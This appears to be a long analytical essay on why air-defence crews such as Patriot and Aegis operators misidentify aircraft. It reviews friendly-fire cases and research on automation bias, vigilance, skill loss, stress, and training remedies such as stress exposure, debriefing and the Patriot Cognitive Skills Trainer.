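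The strongest example of young American soldiers doing well is the defense of Al Udeid, a large air base in Qatar used by US forces. Iran fired ballistic missiles at the base on 23 June 2025. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said about 44 American soldiers had stayed to defend it, alongside Qatari Patriot crews. The oldest was a 28-year-old captain and the youngest a 21-year-old private with less than two years in the Army. The defenders destroyed all but one of the missiles, and a Pentagon spokesman later confirmed that the remaining one had hit the base.

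Some of these soldiers cannot have had the years of practice that Hawley thinks operators need. But Caine did not say which jobs the youngest soldiers did or how much training they had. The engagement also suited Patriot unusually well. The Americans expected the attack, and Qatar had closed its airspace, so nearly everything approaching the base was hostile. Operating the system correctly under fire was a real achievement, but the crews had little need to tell friend from enemy, the task at which crews failed in 2003.

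On 2 March 2026, local time, during the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. Many friendly aircraft were in the sky, and Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which include ground-based Patriot systems. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible.

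If those people are right, the case is not evidence about crews who supervise automated launchers. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* still used it to warn about AI systems, while acknowledging that the cause might not be known soon.

In December 2026, an American F-16 crashed into the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire caused the crash, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* reported that the pilot ejected and was in good condition. Until investigators identify a weapon and a cause, the crash is not evidence about any crew's preparation.

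### Why combat records are hard to read

The Vincennes case shows that a crew with the highest training rating can misread correct data, and Al Udeid shows that a unit with very young soldiers can defeat a missile attack. Neither case can show how much an extra month of training changes the chance of a mistake, because that requires comparing crews that trained for different lengths of time and faced similar situations.

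Militaries investigate failures far more closely than successes. After an Iranian drone killed six soldiers in Kuwait, the Army wrote a report of nearly 400 pages, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The public account of the defence of Al Udeid consists largely of officials' statements. An investigator who studied Al Udeid as closely as Fogarty studied the Vincennes might also find that crews pressed wrong buttons and ignored warnings, but without causing harm.

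This imbalance makes it easy to mistake a common condition for a cause. Suppose investigators examined ten shootdowns and found that eight of the ships had trained too little with their group. If eight in ten of all ships had trained equally little, the finding would not show that too little training made a shootdown more likely. The two-day group sail before the Gettysburg's deployment may well have been inadequate, but judging its effect would require knowing how long other carrier groups had practised before they defended themselves in the Red Sea without hitting a friendly aircraft.

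Correct decisions not to fire are the hardest to count because they leave no wreckage and are rarely reported. Fogarty's inquiry is unusual in giving a partial count. From 2 June to 2 July 1988, American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. None led to a shootdown. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, so the crews challenged roughly one in every 2,000.

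These counts do not mean that the crews' error rate was one in 150 or one in several thousand, because most airliners flew high and were easy to identify, and few of the challenges can have come during a gun battle. But they do show that one disaster can follow many routine successes. No comparable count is public for Patriot crews in 2003.

The USS Sides is the nearest thing to a comparison group. She was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same airliner and did not fire. Her captain judged that it was no threat, and two of her sailors recognised it as a commercial flight. This does not establish that she had the better crew. The airliner was not heading for the Sides, and her captain reasoned partly that an F-14 had limited ability to attack ships, which suggests that he had not ruled out a fighter. The two sailors said that they had reported a commercial flight, but the officer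 who should have received the report did not remember hearing it. The Sides may have had the same kind of communication failure as the Vincennes, and nobody would have looked for it if the Vincennes had not fired.

Crews with more training or better equipment may also get harder assignments. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf by saying it was the best ship for countering Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles. The Army moved experienced Patriot operators into units about to deploy. A simple comparison could then make experienced crews look worse than beginners, because the experienced crews would face more of the confusing situations in which mistakes happen. The comparison can also be biased in favor of experienced crews if commanders give them better communications and more support.

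Crews can also fail by not defending their ship. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The United States then clarified its rules so that captains knew they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Fogarty lists the Stark attack among the considerations behind Rogers's decision to fire. Training that made every crew slower to shoot might have saved Flight 655, but it could also leave another ship undefended. A count of friendly-fire incidents would reflect the benefit of such training but not that risk.

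The tapes from the Vincennes show that much better evidence is possible. They recorded what the radar detected and what most of the operators did with that information, down to individual button presses. Similar recordings from watches on which nobody fired would show how often crews correctly held fire on an ambiguous track, and whether crews with more training did so more reliably.

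## What experiments show about attention, skill loss and stress

Unlike combat investigators, experimenters can record every correct decision as well as every mistake, and they can compare groups of people who differ in only one respect. But their experiments are less realistic than combat. Most participants are students or other civilians, the equipment fails far more often than a fielded weapon would, and nobody's life is at risk.

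In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues concluded from this kind of research that human limitations make it "nearly impossible" for operators to compensate for an unreliable machine. The experiments do show that people often fail to do so, but the failure rate varies a great deal with the conditions, some of which an army can change.

### Watching for a rare event

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator on anti-submarine patrol could keep watch before missing targets. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this with a clock hand that moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. Participants watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half hour. He reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they missed about one in six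 double jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from experiments of this kind. Performance starts to fall at that point, but Mackworth's participants still caught about three-quarters of the jumps at the end. Hawley and colleagues add that designers often make operators write a log to keep them alert, but this does not work well because people can make the entries without thinking about them.

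Mackworth's participants had only one task and no computer to help them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied a task closer to a supervisor's job. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

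After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those whose automation had changing reliability caught about four-fifths. Participants did very well when watching the gauges was their only task. They could therefore see the malfunctions, but stopped looking for them when they had other work and the automation seemed predictable.

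Boredom on a long watch, the problem Mackworth studied, might make an operator miss a track. An operator might also miss one while busy with something else for a few minutes, when the computer appears to have everything under control. These are different problems, although General Vane complained about both at once. A shorter shift could help with the boredom but would do little for a busy operator.

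Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone watching several displays should look least often at those that seldom need attention, and will sometimes miss a failure even with the best possible division of time. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter has to show that people looked less often than they should have. This objection affects who is to blame for a missed failure more than it affects the risk of one. If a sensible operator would still miss the failure, telling operators to be more vigilant will not help much, and the designers have to give them less to watch or a better way to notice problems.

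One possible design varies how much of the work the computer does during the task. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment from Parasuraman's group in which people performed better when the division of work between person and computer changed than when it stayed fixed. An operator who occasionally does the work by hand has to look at the data again. Patriot's all-or-none automatic mode gives its crew little opportunity to work by hand.

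In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that both beginners and experts become complacent, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) tested air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. The controllers found conflicts sooner and more accurately with a reliable aid than without one, but their performance dropped significantly when the aid was imperfect. They also felt more confident about working without the imperfect aid than without the reliable one.

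### When the computer gives wrong advice

Crews can miss a failure, but they can also err by looking at the display and accepting what it shows, as the crews did in both Patriot shootdowns.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied this kind of error in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants used an automated aid to pick the most dangerous enemy target and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the aid only organised the information they needed, and three others recommended decisions in different ways. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

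People were faster when the advice was correct and less accurate when it was incorrect. When the aids were 80% reliable, errors by those that recommended a decision reduced accuracy more than errors by the one that organised information. At 60% reliability, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. People seem to have relied more on recommendations that were usually right, and checked them less. The experiment had only 18 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that a Patriot console should make a track's speed, height and flight history at least as prominent as the computer's label for it.

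Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the effects of wrong and missing advice. Participants ran a simulated process-control plant with an aid that worked perfectly several times, then, without warning, gave either an incorrect diagnosis or none. Both failures hurt performance, but the incorrect diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. This experiment is a closer parallel to the crews' situation in 2003 than the gauge-watching experiments, because the participants had no reason to expect the first error.

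Airline pilots have made similar mistakes in a simulator. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) gave 25 of them a false engine-fire warning that the other instruments did not support. Nearly all shut down the engine, although they had said beforehand that such a warning alone would not be enough. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none. The crew of the Vincennes also remembered data that their equipment had never recorded. The pilots' false memories make the psychiatric explanation of that case more plausible and show why an inquiry should not rely on operators' memories when it has no recordings.

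### How reliable an aid has to be

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) to find out when an unreliable aid is worse than none. They compared how often each aid was right with how well people performed with and without it. They fitted a line to the results and found that people on average did better without an aid if it was right less than about 70% of the time. Many engineers now quote a threshold of 70 to 75%. Performance depended more on the aid's reliability when people were busy, presumably because they had less time to check it.

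Whether Patriot is above or below this threshold depends on which accuracy is measured. In the earlier illustration for the 2003 war, the software classified about 99.98% of friendly flights correctly, which is far above the threshold, but a missile symbol would have been right only about 53% of the time, which is well below it. The second figure is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to fire at a symbol.

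Even then, the threshold does not mean that such a crew should switch the computer off. Wickens and Dixon compared people who had an aid with people who could do the task without one, but nobody can intercept a ballistic missile without a computer. The threshold is also an average over many tasks, most of which had failures every few minutes. It is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that, because operators are free to ignore an aid, it can never make them perform worse.

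### Friend or foe, with advice from an AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by their shape, practised on five pictures with feedback, and then classified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

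People who knew least about AI switched their answers about 20% of the time after it advised them. The rate was 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it too much, and only more thorough teaching would correct this.

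There are several reasons to be cautious about applying this to missile crews. Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, including switches to the correct answer, so a higher rate does not always mean more automation bias. Very few people were at the upper end of the scale, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Participants also averaged only 53% in practice, when guessing would have produced 50%, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. People who got every practice picture right switched about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

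That last comparison may matter more for training than the curve does, because it suggests that people who can do the task themselves depend less on the machine, regardless of how much they know about AI in general.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

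Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education, which includes courses on AI, may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, averaging 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for this, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar. The cadets all came from one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

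The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and interpret this as a reluctance to follow algorithms, which military education had not reduced. But the 45% may be a poor measure of distrust. They write that they analysed only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they list 2,108 trials, which is close to the total of about 2,084 easier trials with AI advice of any kind that the design would have produced. If they included all of these, a participant who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected the advice.

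Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a computer's correct identification of an airliner. That goes further than the official inquiry, which found that the crew misread or overlooked data, not that they weighed the computer's judgment and overruled it.

The cadets did respond sensibly to one piece of information, how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the survey described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was still undergoing testing. The civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. The Army left information about the Patriot software's errors out of its courses, so crews in 2003 did not have it. The cadets' results suggest that people with some military education would use such information.

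### What people forget when a machine does the work

Skill decay is one of the two main problems that Hawley and colleagues associate with supervisory control, but they give no measurements of it. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 publications in other fields on how well people performed a skill after a period without practice. The loss was about a tenth of a standard deviation within a day and 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a normal distribution, the typical person after more than a year without practice would perform worse than about 92% of people did at the end of training.

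Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed. An operator returning to the console after a long absence may therefore work quickly and look competent while making more mistakes. This would be especially dangerous in units that reward fast drills.

The people in these studies had stopped practising altogether. Patriot operators keep using their consoles, but part of the mental work is automated. Airline pilots are in a similar position. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. They varied how much of the automation was working, graded the pilots' flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

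The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

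Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. Some may never have been good at navigating without a map. But the pattern fits the larger review, and it is worrying for air defence because a tactical control officer's job consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that the pilots did badly.

More recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out growths in the bowel. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 examinations. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.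 This was not a randomised experiment, and changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. If the AI did cause it, then experienced specialists became worse at finding growths unaided within months.

Beginners, by contrast, may never learn to do what the machine does for them. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower in an examination without it. A second chatbot gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers. Students who used it did even better in practice, and did about as well in the examination as those who had practised without a chatbot.

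This result supports Klein's warning that people who receive finished answers stop searching for themselves, although teenagers learning algebra are very different from soldiers in a control station. The result with the second chatbot is more useful because it suggests that a Patriot trainer could keep the computer in the exercise and still teach judgment, for instance by hiding the computer's label for a track until the trainee has offered one.

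### Stress, haste and lack of sleep

In *Decision Making under Stress* (1987), Giora Keinan studied how fear affects the way people choose between options. He had 101 participants solve problems on a computer, some of them under the threat of electric shocks. Those who expected shocks often answered before looking at all the options, and they went through the options in a less orderly way. Keinan never delivered any shocks, so the threat alone was enough to cause this.

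A crew that fires on the first plausible explanation of a track makes the same kind of error as Keinan's participants did when they answered too early. But a Patriot crew under real attack could also lose by answering too late, a risk the participants did not face.

Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) combined 51 studies in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* and found that acute stress impaired two abilities. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, fell by about 0.2 standard deviations. Cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or ways of seeing a problem, fell by about 0.3. These effects are small. A typical person under stress would still be more flexible than about 38% of calm people.

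An operator needs flexibility to drop the idea that a track is a missile when the evidence changes. In most of these studies, the stress came from tasks such as giving a speech to strangers or holding a hand in ice water, so the results don't show that an attack on the operator's own position would also have a small effect.

The effect of haste is harder to isolate. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers more often on the harder pictures, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI and 4 points when it came from a human. The harder level combined shorter times with hidden features of the aircraft, so either could have caused the increase. Since the increase was about as large for human advice, people under pressure seem to rely on whatever help they have, as the Vincennes crew did on colleagues, and not on computers in particular.

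Lack of sleep has large effects on attention and thinking. Lieberman, Bathalon and colleagues (2005), in *Severe Decrements in Cognition Function and Mood Induced by Sleep Loss, Heat, Dehydration, and Undernutrition during Simulated Combat*, tested 31 members of an elite Army unit during a 53-hour exercise in which they slept about three hours. Their vigilance, reaction time, memory and reasoning became much worse. The exercise was harsher than a normal shift in a control station. The soldiers were also hot, hungry and short of water, so sleep loss does not account for the whole decline.

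*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) reports an experiment in which people used a decision aid to supervise a simulated life-support system, once in the daytime and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. The aid helped them maintain their performance when they were tired, and they checked its advice more carefully than when they were rested. Fatigue therefore does not necessarily make people accept whatever a computer recommends. The participants may have known they were impaired and compensated for it. The simulation gave them time to do so, but a tired officer with ten seconds to decide may not have time to check the advice.

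### From the laboratory to the control station

The most obvious difference between these experiments and a missile battery is how often the automation fails. It failed every few minutes in the complacency experiments, while a crew on deployment might wait months for a dangerous error. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) reduced the number of failures to one. Participants were less likely to catch the failure if it happened near the end of a half-hour session than near the beginning.

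Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on screening luggage at airports. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%. An operator who has never seen the computer mislabel an aircraft is probably less likely to notice such an error than a participant who has seen three that afternoon, so laboratory studies make supervision look easier in this respect than it is.

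Students, controllers and airline pilots all miss failures and accept wrong advice, so soldiers very likely do too. But the cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, so an error rate from one group is a poor estimate for another. No experiment described here tested Patriot crews who had worked together for a year on their own equipment.

Danger is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. *Experimental Studies of Psychological Stress in Man* (Berkun, Bialek and colleagues, 1962) describes how US Army researchers did so by deceiving soldiers. They put recruits on a military aircraft, staged an engine failure and led them to believe that the plane was about to crash. The recruits then had to fill in complicated forms and answer questions about emergency instructions, and they made more mistakes than soldiers who had no reason to be afraid. This is some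 of the best evidence that fear for one's life impairs even paperwork, but modern rules on informed consent would prohibit repeating the experiment with a missile crew.

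## Whether training can prepare crews for stress and surprise

Researchers can test such training by preparing one group of people for stress or surprise, training another group in the usual way, and comparing the two afterwards, although they can no longer make soldiers believe that they are about to die. Trials with naval officers, pilots and police officers have mostly found that the special training helps. The Army has tried two remedies on Patriot soldiers, but the published accounts give no figures showing whether the soldiers made better firing decisions as a result.

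### The Navy's research after the Vincennes

In 1990, two years after USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Researchers linked desktop computers into a simplified warship control room, where teams fought simulated air battles against aircraft whose intentions were often unclear. The psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas collected the main results in *Making Decisions under Stress* (1998).

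When there is time, a leader can ask for an aircraft's altitude and wait for the answer, but in a crisis team members may have to send information before anyone asks for it. For *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams of naval officers to recognise signs of stress in one another and then switch to sending information unprompted. In one version of the training, leaders also gave brief, regular summaries of the situation. The teams did better after the training than before it, and better than a control group. Regular summaries might have exposed the disagreement on the Vincennes about the airliner's altitude.

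In a chapter of the 1998 book, Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson addressed a different problem, which is that officers can become too sure of their first explanation. They taught officers to spell out the story behind an assessment, such as an F-14 taking off to attack a ship, and to list what they had to assume to make the story fit. The officers then imagined that an infallible crystal ball had shown the story to be false, and had to explain the same evidence in another way. In tests, officers who had learned this method noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations than officers who had not.

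The method includes a quick check on whether there is time to think further. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide would have none, so it would have to do most of this thinking before the battle, by working out what besides a missile could produce a missile symbol.

The Navy's researchers also changed how teams reviewed their exercises. In guided team self-correction, the leader asks the team for good and bad examples of how its members shared information, spoke on the radio, backed one another up and took the initiative. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues reported in *Guided Team Self-Correction* (2008) that teams using this method worked together better and got better results than teams that had conventional debriefings.

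Debriefing has some of the best support of any remedy. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) and found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average. This is encouraging because poor feedback was one of the main faults Hawley's team saw in Patriot units, and better debriefing requires few resources.

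These experiments mostly tested people in simulators soon after the training, so they cannot show whether a ship's crew would still use the methods six months into a deployment. Hawley and Mares nevertheless consider the Navy's conclusions relevant to Patriot. They report that the Navy found that good decisions depend on situation awareness, which requires deep technical and tactical expertise. The Navy also decided to train whole teams as well as individuals, and to teach them to adapt when a situation does not fit a drill.

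Teamwork training could be especially useful to Patriot units because their members change so often. Hawley and Mares cite research on Army aircrews in which training in crew coordination worked as well as keeping the same people together. But in the 1997 experiment with Patriot crews, communication training did not help. This may be because the aircrews already knew their individual jobs well, whereas people who cannot interpret a track have little useful to tell one another about it. Hawley and Mares also think teamwork training has to build on solid individual skills.

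### Stress exposure training

James Driskell and Joan Johnston describe stress exposure training in another chapter of the Navy book. It has three phases:

1. Trainees learn what stress does to people. A missile crew might learn that fear narrows attention to the most threatening track, and that a racing heart is normal and does not mean they are losing control.
2. They practise ways of coping while conditions are still calm. They might learn to control their breathing, or to check a track's altitude, speed and identification in the same order every time.
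3. They perform the actual task while instructors gradually add noise, time pressure and extra work. Instructors start gently because too much stress early on interferes with learning.

The method grew out of stress inoculation training, which psychologists developed to treat anxiety. In *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (1996), Saunders, Driskell and colleagues combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. The correlation between receiving the training and performing well under stress was about 0.30. If the groups were equal in size and scores were normally distributed, the typical trained person would have done better than about 73% of untrained people.

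The correlation with reduced anxiety about performance was larger, at about 0.51. People may therefore feel much calmer after this training but perform only somewhat better, so a crew's confidence is a poor measure of whether the training worked. Many participants were students anxious about exams or public speaking, which are much milder threats than a missile.

No instructor can reproduce the exact stress of a real attack, so stress training helps a missile crew only if its benefit carries over to new conditions. Driskell, Johnston and Salas tested this in *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?* (2001). They trained people on one task under one source of stress, then changed either the task or the stress. The benefit persisted in both cases. However, the experiment used laboratory tasks and mild stress, such as noise and time pressure, so the new conditions did not differ greatly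 from those in training.

In *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight* (2011), McClernon and colleagues taught 30 people with no flying experience to use a flight simulator. Half of them, chosen at random, practised coping with stress while exposed to painfully cold water. All 30 then flew a real light aircraft. Those with the stress training flew more smoothly, and flight instructors rated them higher.

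The police have come closest to training with real danger. In *Training with Anxiety* (2011), Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans had 27 officers practise shooting. One group faced an opponent who fired back with painful soap cartridges, and the other practised without this threat. Before the training, both groups shot less accurately when someone was firing at them. Afterwards, being fired at no longer made the first group less accurate, even four months later.

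A Patriot crew's hardest task, however, is deciding whether to fire, and the police research on such decisions is less encouraging. Nieuwenhuys, Geert Savelsbergh and Oudejans studied decisions to shoot in *Persistence of Threat-Induced Errors in Police Officers' Shooting Decisions* (2015). Officers had to fire at armed suspects and spare unarmed ones, sometimes under threat from a device that could shoot plastic pellets at them. After an hour of practice, the threat still led them to make more mistakes. Longer training might have done more, but these results suggest that practising under stress may help people carry out a decision more than it helps them make the right one.

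### Deliberate practice in a Patriot unit

The Army's first trial with Patriot soldiers concerned how instructors teach. Hawley's team and the air defence school set up a demonstration of coached, deliberate practice. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that they wanted to learn what such training would look like for Patriot, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it.

The demonstration focused on the middle of a crew's training. Units normally practised on simulation software built into Patriot's own consoles, but Hawley's team had concluded that this did not prepare crews for the advanced facility where they would later train with the rest of the chain of command. The demonstration gave soldiers from an operational unit separate training equipment, new lessons and experienced operators as instructors.

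Hawley reports that the results were "positive" on all three questions. He does not give the number of soldiers, their scores or the results of any comparison group, and his own team designed the project. The soldiers received the new equipment, lessons and instructors together, so readers cannot tell from this account how much of any improvement came from deliberate practice.

Afterwards, air defence leaders became more receptive to separate training equipment, and units became able to acquire it. But there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. Hawley blames old habits and a growing preoccupation with training technology. He argues that decades of military research show that the design of the instruction often matters more than the equipment or how realistic it is.

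Practical reasons probably contributed too. A unit can install a simulator without changing anyone's duties, but deliberate practice requires an expert to sit with each crew for many hours. Patriot units, with their constant turnover and part-time trainers, had few such experts.

How the Army designed courses may have been another obstacle. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) reports that military course designers traditionally start from a list of individual tasks and pay little attention to critical decisions or teamwork. A skill such as doubting a plausible track has no obvious place on such a list. The paper proposed adding an analysis of what experts and teams do, and the air defence school agreed to try this on Patriot training.

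### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues developed a cheaper remedy that needs no coach, the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer. This desktop program has five modules set in an imaginary war in the south-eastern United States. Trainees look at a series of still radar pictures and a page of facts about each situation. They choose what to do and mark which facts influenced them, and the program compares their answers with those of a panel of experienced Patriot operators. The advanced modules delay this feedback, so trainees may learn that a decision was bad only when they see its disastrous consequences. They then get a chance to reconsider.

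The researchers tested the program on 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg, who used it for an average of 2 hours and 13 minutes. They had no control group and did not test the soldiers' decisions before and after using it. The soldiers' average score fell from 76% in the first module to between 42% and 53% in the three advanced ones. Because the modules became harder, these scores do not show whether the soldiers were learning.

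The evidence of improvement is self-reported. After the session, the soldiers rated their understanding and skill in eleven areas, both as they had been before the training and as they were afterward. The average rating rose in all eleven, and Graves and colleagues found the increase statistically significant in six, including setting engagement priorities and anticipating the launch of anti-radiation missiles.

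Countering misclassified tracks, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, was not among the six areas with significant results. Its average rating rose from 3.7 to 4.3 on a scale of 0 to 7, which narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The difference between the six areas and the other five is therefore small. Running eleven tests also gives researchers a good chance of finding at least one significant result by luck. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.005, and the lowest in the study was 0.009.

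The scoring also has a weakness, because it rewards agreement with the panel. Some soldiers disputed the experts' answers, and one pointed out that his battery's procedures called for something different. Two became visibly frustrated after giving low priority to a swarm of radar-attacking drones, an unfamiliar threat that the experts considered much more serious. Graves and colleagues suggest that an instructor could turn such disagreements into useful discussions. A soldier working alone might just learn to guess what the panel prefers.

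The program also puts all the facts about a problem on one page. On a real console, operators have to find them using switches and tabs, and the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked some of the information altogether. The program may therefore teach soldiers to weigh evidence without teaching them to look for it.

Even so, it has practical advantages. It contains no secret information, so soldiers can use it on an ordinary computer, and 18 of the 20 found its scenarios realistic. It can also give operators, in an afternoon, the kind of decision they might otherwise wait years to face. The Army could find out whether it works by giving it to half of a larger group of soldiers and then testing all of them on unfamiliar battles at a real console.

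In the later study *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators about what crews most needed to learn. The participants ranked eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, at 6.9. Automation bias averaged only 3.0, and most of the soldiers said that the Army had stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply accept the system's recommendation to fire.

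That could mean training since 2003 has worked. But the airline pilots who accepted a false fire warning had also said beforehand that they would need more evidence. Interviews cannot show whether the Patriot soldiers judged themselves more accurately than the pilots did. The most experienced people worried more about automation bias and thought operators could still rely too much on the system in other ways.

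The two problems are also related, because an operator who does not know how a fault affects the display has no reason to question what it shows. Drzymala and colleagues therefore recommend teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, as well as which buttons to press. This is one of seven changes they propose, along with standard measures of supervisory skill, but they did not test any of them.

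### How a surprise becomes a drill

The Defense Science Board called for surprises in training, and an instructor can create one simply by adding a false track to a simulated battle. But a crew could master one surprise and still be unprepared for the next, as the hypothetical exercises below show.

| Exercise | What the instructors insert | What the crew does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A false missile track on the battery's own radar | Trusts the symbol and fires | Friendly aircraft lost |
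| 2 | The same false track | Calls the neighbouring battery, which sees no missile, and holds fire | Correct |
| 3 | The same false track | Makes the same call, only faster | Correct |
| 4 | The same false track | Recognises the scenario and holds fire at once | Correct |
| 5 | Interference that creates a false track on both radars | Calls the neighbour, which confirms a missile, and fires | Friendly aircraft lost |
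| 6 | A real missile while the neighbour's radar is under repair | Calls the neighbour, which sees no missile, and holds fire | Missile hits its target |

By the third exercise, the crew has learned to hold fire if the neighbouring battery sees no missile. This rule works until the fifth exercise, when the neighbouring battery has the same fault, as may have happened before the loss of the F/A-18. In the sixth exercise, the crew follows the rule and ignores a real attack. An evaluator who stopped after the fourth exercise would have recorded three correct decisions in a row and certified the crew.

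Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and begin to "game" it. They give no measurements to support this figure. If it is right, a crew that fought two simulated battles a week would need about 35 new scenarios a year, each written by someone with expert knowledge.

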